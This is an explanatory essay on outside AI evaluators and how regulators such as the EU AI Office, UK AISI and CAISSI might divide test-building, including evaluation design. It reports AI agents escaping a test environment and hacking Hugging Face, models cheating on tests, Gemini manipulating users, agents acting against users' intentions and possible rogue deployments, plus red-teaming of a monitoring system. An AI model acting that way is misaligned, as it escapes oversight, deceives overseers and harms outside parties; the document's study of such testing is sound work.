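# Outside AI safety organisations as suppliers of tests that help regulators identify dangerous AI systems

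## What regulators need to find out, and who makes the tests

Third-party evaluators are nonprofits and companies outside government that test artificial intelligence systems developed by others. Governments turn to them because the officials who must judge whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is dangerous often lack their own tests, specialists to write them, and reliable access to the model. Public bodies now buy tests from these groups and use tests the groups publish, and they have begun to write outside checking into law.

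Regulators need to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the people who operate it. The developer holds most of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes what OpenAI offered to four outside assessors in November 2026, which is a fair list of what a regulator would want: saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the researchers who did the work. An ordinary customer sees only the finished product with its protections switched on, which may refuse to talk about viruses while still containing the knowledge.

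In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions that METR, the most prominent nonprofit evaluator, said an investigation of such an event should answer: which models took part, which protections were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether some part of their training produced the behaviour. METR argued that outside experts must be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to answer these questions. No outsider had a right to do either, and Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams in *'Urgency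 Is Real'* (2026), wrote that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

### The kinds of test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing.

A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Latest from the FMF* that the test responds to the worry that frontier models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it. That depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's success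 at a task over what they could do without it. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the company Scale AI, and colleagues from Oxford, Berkeley and SecureBio studied whether novices do better at computer-based biology tasks with a language model than with the internet alone, as the Hindustan Times recounts in *Silicon meets DNA*.

A propensity evaluation tests whether a system does harmful things that nobody asked it to do. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard tests by accessing hidden information that could help it pass, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The finding concerns propensity because the model could have attempted the tasks honestly but cheated instead.

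A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects misuse or misbehaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring its activity. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found a weakness in one of the safeguards on Google's Gemini. The model refused a direct request to promote mass violence, but in FAR.AI's persuasion test it would manipulate users into endorsing such violence. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that backs FAR.AI's work on such tests and so has an interest in its success.

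In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for ways round a system's defences. In an exercise METR published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

An audit is an outside check of a company's safety claims and practices against a standard, so it covers more than a test of one model. METR has come close to this by reviewing sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, but no standard exists for such a review. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. In a statement quoted by CNBC (2026), the company wrote that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or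 how they should report it.

These distinctions affect what an official can do with a result. When a model is very capable at hacking or biology, developers may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. When it lies or does things outside its assignment, they may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An official with only a capability score cannot tell how the released product will respond to a malicious customer, while a safeguard test alone does not show what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguard or stole the model.

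### Legal powers and testing skill

Only some of the public bodies that deal with AI can compel a developer to do anything, though people often call all of them regulators. One that can is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement with their developers and usually have no legal remedy if a developer declines.

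Founders Pledge says that the AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and that nonprofits have stepped in to help. Founders Pledge raises money for those nonprofits, so it has an interest in making this case, but the AI Office's own purchases support it. The Office chose a consortium led by FAR.AI to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio developing the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). It also pays METR for technical advice on loss of control.

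In the United States the gap is wider. Arnold and Llerena argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI laboratories. The probe has legal force, but the commission is not a laboratory for testing models.

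An outside evaluator can offer a public body its skill, but it has no legal power and normally gets access to a system when the developer grants it. NPR reports that even the EU AI Act only recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators.

### The suppliers and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring what AI agents can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. More recently it has studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises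 the conclusion that agents inside those companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the Frontier Risk Report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The two sums are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years. METR's listed supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individual donors, and UK AISI, so a public institute helps to fund an outside organisation whose methods it may use. METR's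 contract with the AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free use of their models.

The other nonprofits are smaller or spread their efforts more widely. Impala's charity database entry, *SECUREBIO INC*, lists Good Ventures and Founders Pledge among SecureBio's donors and puts its 2024 budget at about $4.2 million. That figure predates the European contract. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, it had already won an award from CAISI for biological tests, and during 2025 it briefed CAISI staff and a technical committee that advises on export controls.

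FAR.AI, founded in 2022, researches how AI systems fail under attack and also runs fellowships and conferences. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organisation received more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The money pays for much besides tests for regulators. FAR.AI's main backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund, which also helped pay for SecureBio's virology test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, supports the AI Safety Fund, so even donated money can have a link to the industry.

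Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It began under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and took money from investors led by the fund 50Y. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing fast and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It reserved board seats for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and it set up a separate arm to sell products that monitor AI agents. Philanthropy still funds its governance work and some of its research.

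Apollo's priorities have shifted, which also matters to regulators that rely on it for tests. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranked evaluations second, behind research into how scheming arises, arguing that tests of today's models cannot be used to predict what the next generation will do. The company still runs evaluations and described them as central to its agenda. But a supplier can move its best people to other work for sound scientific reasons and leave a regulator with an outdated test.

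Vals AI sells testing to the developers themselves. Founded in 2024, it raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown this year from eight employees to roughly 30, CNBC reports. Inc. Russia names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor. Vals AI keeps its questions secret so that developers cannot train models on the answers. Most of its tests cover practical work in law, finance and software, but it has added cybersecurity and biosecurity and launched a programme to assess models for US federal agencies. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares the business to the SAT, the American university entrance test, which students pay to take. The comparison is only partly apt, because a developer, unlike a student, can take business worth millions to a more lenient tester.

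Other commercial suppliers include Scale AI, which mainly prepares data for training models and does evaluation as a sideline, and Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can hack. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work of Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, who test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for that work directly. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, many times the resources of any nonprofit in the field.

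### From ARC Evals to the demand of 2026

Outside organisations started before governments did. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group that became METR. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and was called ARC Evals. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would become independent, and in December it took the name METR. The British and American governments announced the first public institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both were then called AI Safety Institutes and are now known as UK AISI and CAISI.

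In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of it supported METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND (2024) said the programme aimed to produce tools that every frontier developer could use to test its systems before release, and promised to share findings with decision-makers.

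Demand for outside evaluators jumped after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help document the Hugging Face attack, and METR took no payment. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. At the end of that month six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California enacted two laws on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems.

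The laboratories then began hosting outside assessors. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as UA.News relays in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

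Most of the new demand comes from the companies being tested, which have their own reasons for it. Experts and former government evaluators suggest in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the developers want public favour and a hand in setting the terms of their own oversight. Whatever their motives, a public body would now be competing with them for the same few specialists. Six people are more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. Barnes has described the shortage as one of talent rather than money. Business Standard reports that METR struggled to hire enough researchers even while advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

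## Choosing what government builds and what it takes from outside

A public body that cannot hire every specialist it wants has to decide which tests its own staff will build and which it will take from METR, SecureBio and other suppliers. The choice depends largely on the body's money, staff and legal powers. UK AISI has money and staff but no power to compel developers. The European AI Office has that power but few people to use it, and the American centre is short of both power and staff.

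### What three public bodies have now

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and can grant more than £15 million to outside researchers. Developers let it test leading models before release. It publishes technical papers and a Frontier AI Trends Report, and it gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't say what period this money covers, so it can't be added to the yearly figure.

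This funding gives the AI Security Institute no legal powers. When asked in Parliament about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute relies on influence instead. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in July 2026 a minister confirmed that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

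CAISI, the American centre, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's earlier *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the British institute almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. AP's ratio fits the published figures better, since the British institute's £66 million is more than $80 million.

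The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that the centre announced in May, in addition to renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. White House officials then had the centre take the announcement down. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued inside the government. By November the centre had still not resumed public reporting,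 and two unnamed former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre is weak despite its skilled staff. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, as its head of AI safety. But neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. The centre had apparently done its testing only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, yet its results seem to have made little difference to the decision. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. This measure is imperfect because the centre may have reported findings privately, but it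 is one of the few that an outsider can check.

The AI Office is in the opposite position. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If it has a serious and well-founded suspicion of systemic risk, it can demand extra safeguards and access to the model, and it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. These details come from tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on reporting by Politico. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation (AP, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery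 and hacking*).

Press coverage of these powers reported the Office's staff numbers but said little about its budget. A Commission official put the total at about 145 staff, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS), and an AI researcher estimated that around 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal gives 37. AP reported 38 additional people, probably referring to the same unit. The unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, and the Commission's rigid pay scales slow its hiring. Dagens PS cites an estimate that the work will need more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

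The unit's best-known publication is a voluntary code of practice that tells developers how to meet their legal duties. Meta has not signed it. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, said at a FAR.AI event that the Commission has ways to make companies use state-of-the-art methods to assess their models. Requiring this would let a small staff get tests done without building them, but Commission staff would still have to recognise a poor test when a company submitted one.

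### Outsiders as a bridge

Officials who need a test this year can get it fastest from outside evaluators who already know how to build one. This is the argument for relying on them while government develops its own capacity. It is strongest for the AI Office, because developers will not delay new models until the Commission has finished hiring.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that government agencies are slower because they tend to spend taxpayers' money cautiously and take time to build capacity in new fields, while small private groups can bet on methods that may not work. If a serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, they say, whoever can build one quickest should do it, alone or with others. For the next two to four years, they suggest that governments pay for some projects through fast grants. Governments could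 also take on part of the legal liability, because small evaluators that are unsure what they could be sued for may accept exploitative contracts.

Thurnherr and colleagues want the interim use of outside testers to lead to a private market that government oversees, but others may expect the state to take over the testing itself. Officials who commission outside work should decide early which they intend, because overseeing a market takes a small group of people with very good judgement, while running the tests takes a large technical staff.

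The best reply is that people learn to test AI systems by doing it themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, advise public institutes to build their expertise by auditing advanced AI themselves. When an institute sends this work outside, its own staff miss the practice, and over time the state can lose the expertise to judge what it buys. Britain's experience also weakens the premise that government cannot recruit. UK AISI, which its leaders say they designed "like a startup in the government", assembled more than 100 technical staff in under three years.

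That does not refute the case for using outside tests as a stopgap in Brussels, where the choice this year is between outside tests and very few tests. It does mean that a government should set out a hiring plan with its first contract, because calling the arrangement temporary has no effect without one.

### A permanent market under licence

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a permanent role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed firm. The government would check whether the firms deliver the outcomes, and could revoke the licences of those that do not. Competition would give the firms a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and the state would not have to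 master each new technique. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a version built around the independent verification organisations (IVOs) of California's new laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, makes a related proposal that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to unpublished company information. It also sets out graded levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

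Thurnherr and colleagues also argue that using outside evaluators makes testing more resilient. Public spending is falling in some countries, and a public institute that loses its money could become a "single point of failure". A larger group of evaluators with varied funding would keep working. This year's events in Washington, which happened after the memo was written, illustrate the point better than its own examples. A few officials ended the public reports of the main American testing body with an instruction. They would have found it harder to stop several private verifiers from publishing, though a government that grants licences can also threaten to revoke them.

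To build such a market, the memo proposes that public bodies publish testing tools, set documentation standards and accredit good evaluators. They could also negotiate access to models for evaluators, who would then depend less on the goodwill of the companies they test.

The most serious objection to Clark and Hadfield's scheme is that it depends on officials being able to see whether a licensed firm has delivered the required outcome. When that outcome is preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, a good verifier and a negligent one will have the same record until the catastrophe occurs. The government would have to examine the verifiers' methods instead, and it would need people who understand them. Even for radio equipment, where Stein and colleagues found that private auditors do most of the work, a public body judges the auditors.

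The structure of the industry makes this harder because a few developers would be the only large customers. A verifier that lost one of them could lose much of its income, and licensing would not remove this conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved where a few companies dominate a market. A licensing system could reduce the number of testers the government employs, but it would still need officials able to reject a verifier's work, and the AI Office and CAISSI have few to spare.

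### Critical tests inside the state

Stein and colleagues examined how nine other auditing regimes, mainly in the United States, divide the work. The regimes included aircraft certification, approval of medical software, cybersecurity of nuclear plants and audits of company accounts. The study split each audit into three jobs: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of all three when a failure could badly hurt third parties, when the risk was uncertain, when checking a company's claims was expensive and when the audit involved sensitive information. The study calls this combination of conditions criticality.

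Public bodies are heavily involved in every step in aviation, where the consequences of failure are serious, while private auditors collect and judge the evidence for the security of radio devices.

The study turns this pattern into a three-step rule. An official first asks how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, independence comes first, and the work should go to a public body or to an auditor that a public body appoints. If it is less critical, the official asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. Finally, the official matches each part of the audit to a suitable auditor.

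Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially white-box tests, in which the tester can examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box tests, in which the tester can see some of them. A private market under public oversight could handle audits of company governance and security, as well as black-box tests, in which the tester only sends requests and reads the answers.

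People who think government should do testing itself give two reasons. First, some tests require secret information that a government cannot share with a contractor. Second, the decision that a model is too dangerous to release affects everyone, so it should rest with officials who answer to the public rather than with a private evaluator, which answers to its board and funders.

Both the evidence and the assumption about accountability have weaknesses. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the nine regimes work. They ranked the cases, observed that high criticality coincides with public involvement, and assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Their comparison therefore shows that governments have tended to keep the most dangerous and secret checks within government, but not whether those checks prevented more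 harm than private ones would have.

State testing can also be hard to scrutinise. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the Trump administration is framing decisions about model safety as national security matters that call for secrecy. In a milder British case, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in September 2026 that its request to meet UK AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date it was then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Testing inside government makes accountability possible, but a legislature still needs a right to the results.

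Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of auditing staff, comparable to nuclear safety or the life sciences. They call the estimate rough, but a workforce of that size would be several times larger than the European unit, and CAISSI could not pay for it on a budget of $10 million. A government that accepts the argument for state testing can today run a handful of tests at most, so it has to choose them well.

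### Limits on development instead of tests

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* rejects all three arrangements, arguing that evaluation regimes take the place of limits on development.

A developer normally builds a model first and has it tested afterwards. By then it has spent the money and faces close competition, and officials have to show that the model is dangerous. Opponents of evaluation regimes would put the burden of proof on the developer, before it builds. They think a developer can simply continue after passing a test and negotiate after failing one. AP points out that the large AI companies can limit the access of the outside evaluators they invite in, or do without them altogether.

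Events in summer 2026 strengthen this case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and Anthropic said soon afterwards that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as AP reported. If a model can do damage during an evaluation, a rule triggered by the result comes too late to prevent that damage.

Supporters of evaluation can answer that most limits depend on tests to show when they should apply. The Commission can use its strongest power, ordering the withdrawal of a model, only if it has a well-founded suspicion of systemic risk. If the model has not yet caused harm, officials would have little besides test results on which to base that suspicion. A rule that stops development when models reach some dangerous ability also requires a test for that ability.

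This answer covers only limits that depend on what a model can do. Inspectors could enforce a flat cap on the computing power used for training by checking data centres, without testing any models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of limit a government could get adopted and keep in force. A flat cap would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones, and a government would need evidence of danger to persuade people to accept that. Evaluations have provided much of this evidence so far.

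The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable are evidence for both sides. They show that a government can block a frontier model quickly without a mature testing regime. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Developers would have little reason to trust limits set that way, and the public could not tell whether the limits applied to the right models.

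The critics are right that a testing programme does not justify delaying a decision on limits. A government that adopts a cap might also want to know what the models beneath it can do, so it would still have to decide who builds the tests.

### Sorting the tests one by one

Thurnherr and colleagues ask who should build each test, whereas the first three positions treat testing as one activity with one proper owner. Their memo describes four options. A public institute can build a test alone, which protects secrets and independence but costs a great deal. It can build the test jointly with hired experts, which adds specialist skill but requires more coordination. It can give grants to outsiders who work independently, which encourages experiment but makes quality harder to control. Or government can have the AI companies build the test, which draws on deep expertise but creates the clearest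 conflict of interest. The memo's many authors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, whose organisations stand to gain from some of these answers.

The memo refers to nine criteria but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and how closely the builder's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the builder needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others could verify that the finished test works. The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standard the method has become.

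The official first rules out anyone who lacks the expertise, clearance, access or money to build the test. The official then judges which of the remaining candidates is suitable, considering who would produce an effective test fastest and whether that builder is independent enough given the stakes. If the builder's interests differ from the public's, the official also asks whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, and how long that would take.

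One of the memo's worked examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The memo has no example on long software tasks like those METR uses to measure time horizons, but its criteria apply to them just as well.

| Criterion | Test that needs classified weapons knowledge | Test of long software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, and available among government weapons specialists | Common among software engineers outside government |
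| Secret information | Possibly classified material, closed to most outsiders | No state secrets, though the tasks must stay out of training data |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | High, and outside groups already have working tests |
| Incentives | Very large potential harm calls for a publicly accountable builder | Serious potential harm, but an evaluator without company income may be independent enough |
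| Access to the model | Extensive, including attempts to defeat its safeguards | Ordinary access to write the tasks, more to bring out a model's best performance |
| Cost | Cleared specialists and secure premises | Many hours of skilled human work, plus computing |
| Technical skill | Adversarial testing and elicitation | Building realistic tasks and the tools an agent needs, a skill found in a few outside groups |
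| Verification | Only people with clearance can check it | A public body can rerun the tasks and inspect the scoring |

For the weapons test, the first step nearly settles who should build it. Some private staff hold security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues note that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible in some areas of national security. Even an excellent evaluator is not a candidate without clearance. The second step confirms the choice, because the potential harm is very large and hardly anyone outside government could discover that the test was faulty, so the builder's incentives have to be right from the start. The memo concludes that public institutes and related government bodies should build this test. Where they lack a skill such as elicitation, they could hire cleared experts.

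The first step leaves more candidates for the software test, since METR, a commercial evaluator, a developer or a well-staffed public institute could build it. METR or a group like it could build it fastest, because it already has tasks and knows how long they take skilled people. Relying on the developer alone would not give an independent test. The strongest reason to use an outside group is that a public body can check the work afterwards. An institute's staff can try a sample of the tasks, look for scoring errors and run the test again on another model, all of which costs much less than building it. The sensible choice is to fund an outside group and require it to hand over the tasks and the records of how it made them.

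Secrecy explains the difference, rather than the severity of the harm, since both tests address risks that could be grave. Secrecy reduces both the number of people who can build a test and the number who could catch a builder's mistake. The state has little choice but to do the work itself when both groups are small, but it can let others build and concentrate on checking when both are large.

These answers can change. If a law attached an automatic penalty to a score on the software test, developers would have far more to gain from influencing the test, and a public body might want to run it even if somebody else had written it. If developers began to train models on the tasks, the group that wrote the tasks would have to keep more of them secret, and verification would get harder. The memo warns that risks and methods will change, and it advises public bodies to keep reviewing the criteria.

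Government also should not treat every biological test as classified. Thurnherr and colleagues stress that much biological testing, such as SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, needs no clearance. To study whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon using unclassified information, the memo recommends paying several outside groups and perhaps also requiring AI companies to build tests that officials can verify. It recommends the same for black-box tests of whether a model can be misused for hacking.

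The European purchases described earlier largely follow this pattern, with SecureBio building biological tests and METR advising on loss of control. They do not cover the few tests that need weapons secrets, which a unit of 36 people would struggle to build. The memo suggests that institutes in countries with frontier developers could build and run highly critical tests on behalf of others. Britain and the United States are the obvious candidates. The AI Office would then depend on a foreign government for some of its most serious evidence, and it might have to defend a fine or a recall with a result it could not show to the company.

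## Building a test for a dangerous capability

Public institutes and outside suppliers make the same choices, in roughly the same order, when they build a capability evaluation. They first decide which harm to worry about and which step towards it to test. Then they write the tasks, find people to compare the model with, try to get the model's best performance, score the results and decide what score should cause alarm. An official who commissions a test should be able to follow the whole process, because careful work on the later steps cannot make up for a bad choice at the start.

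### The threat model and the step to test

The builder starts from a threat model, which sets out step by step how an AI system could lead to serious harm, who would do the harm and what they would have to do to succeed. Without one, a test of "biology" or "hacking" could measure almost anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) considers a novice with no teacher who wants to learn the laboratory skills for producing a virus. UK AISI built a simulated network attack around an intruder who wants to steal data from a company. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that METR was interested in whether AI could speed up its own development, so it assembled tasks that indicate whether agents could assist in AI research.

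A government agency can choose which threat to test for and leave the rest to the supplier. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of chemistry questions, under a research agreement with the American centre CAISSI. The company asked which area of national security to start with and the government picked chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This division of work is sensible because officials may have intelligence about which weapons people are trying to make.

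A threat model usually has many steps, and testing all of them would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. The builder therefore looks for the step where an AI system's help would matter most, which should be one that is hard for the person in the threat model and that advice can make easier. If a novice can already complete a step using a search engine, a model that scores highly on it adds little danger. If the obstacle is obtaining a controlled material, even a model that gives expert advice may not help much.

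SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test focuses on troubleshooting failed laboratory work. Published papers describe how a procedure should go, but people mostly learn to rescue a failed one from experienced colleagues. A model that can troubleshoot could take the colleague's place. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the test. Leaving it out lets more people handle the test safely, but an official who relies on the test has to assume that skill with ordinary virology carries over to dangerous virology.

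UK AISI's network attack test covers a whole chain of steps. One reason is that many frontier models now score highly on routine hacking tests, which Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes as a growing problem for evaluators. Another is that a real intruder has to use what they learn at one step to succeed at the next, and tests of separate skills don't measure that.

### Four ways to set the tasks

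A set of expert questions costs the least to run. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in SecureBio's test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an edition with 279 questions, fewer than the 322 that the Frontier Model Forum counts. Of the 279, 172 require the model to look at an image. Beam's testers left these out, so their result covers only the remaining 107 questions and is not comparable with a score on the full set. Officials comparing two "virology test" scores should check that both models answered the same questions.

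DualChem has 600 questions, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctorates, on subjects that include molecular design and synthesis procedures. Earlier chemistry tests tended to measure either what a model knows or whether it refuses an openly harmful request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had to combine several of them to cover both, and found that DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3 per cent of the harmful questions in one set. DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous. They concern chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, so the same question can reveal both what a model knows and how it judges the risk.

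Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about 50 per cent of questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Their assessments of how serious each question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually still answered. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

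Scale also presents DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get. But like the virology test, it measures how good a model's advice is, not whether a novice could use it.

In an agent task, the model gets instructions and a computer and has to do the work itself. Unlike a question set, this shows whether the model can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 such tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a skilled person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems take eight hours each. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster without breaking it.

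These tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. A tidy test is still a reasonable guide to some harmful work, such as finding a flaw in a program, because that work is also well defined and easy to check. For a regulator's purposes, Witkin therefore goes too far in *Against the METR graph* by arguing that the tasks are so contrived that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten society.

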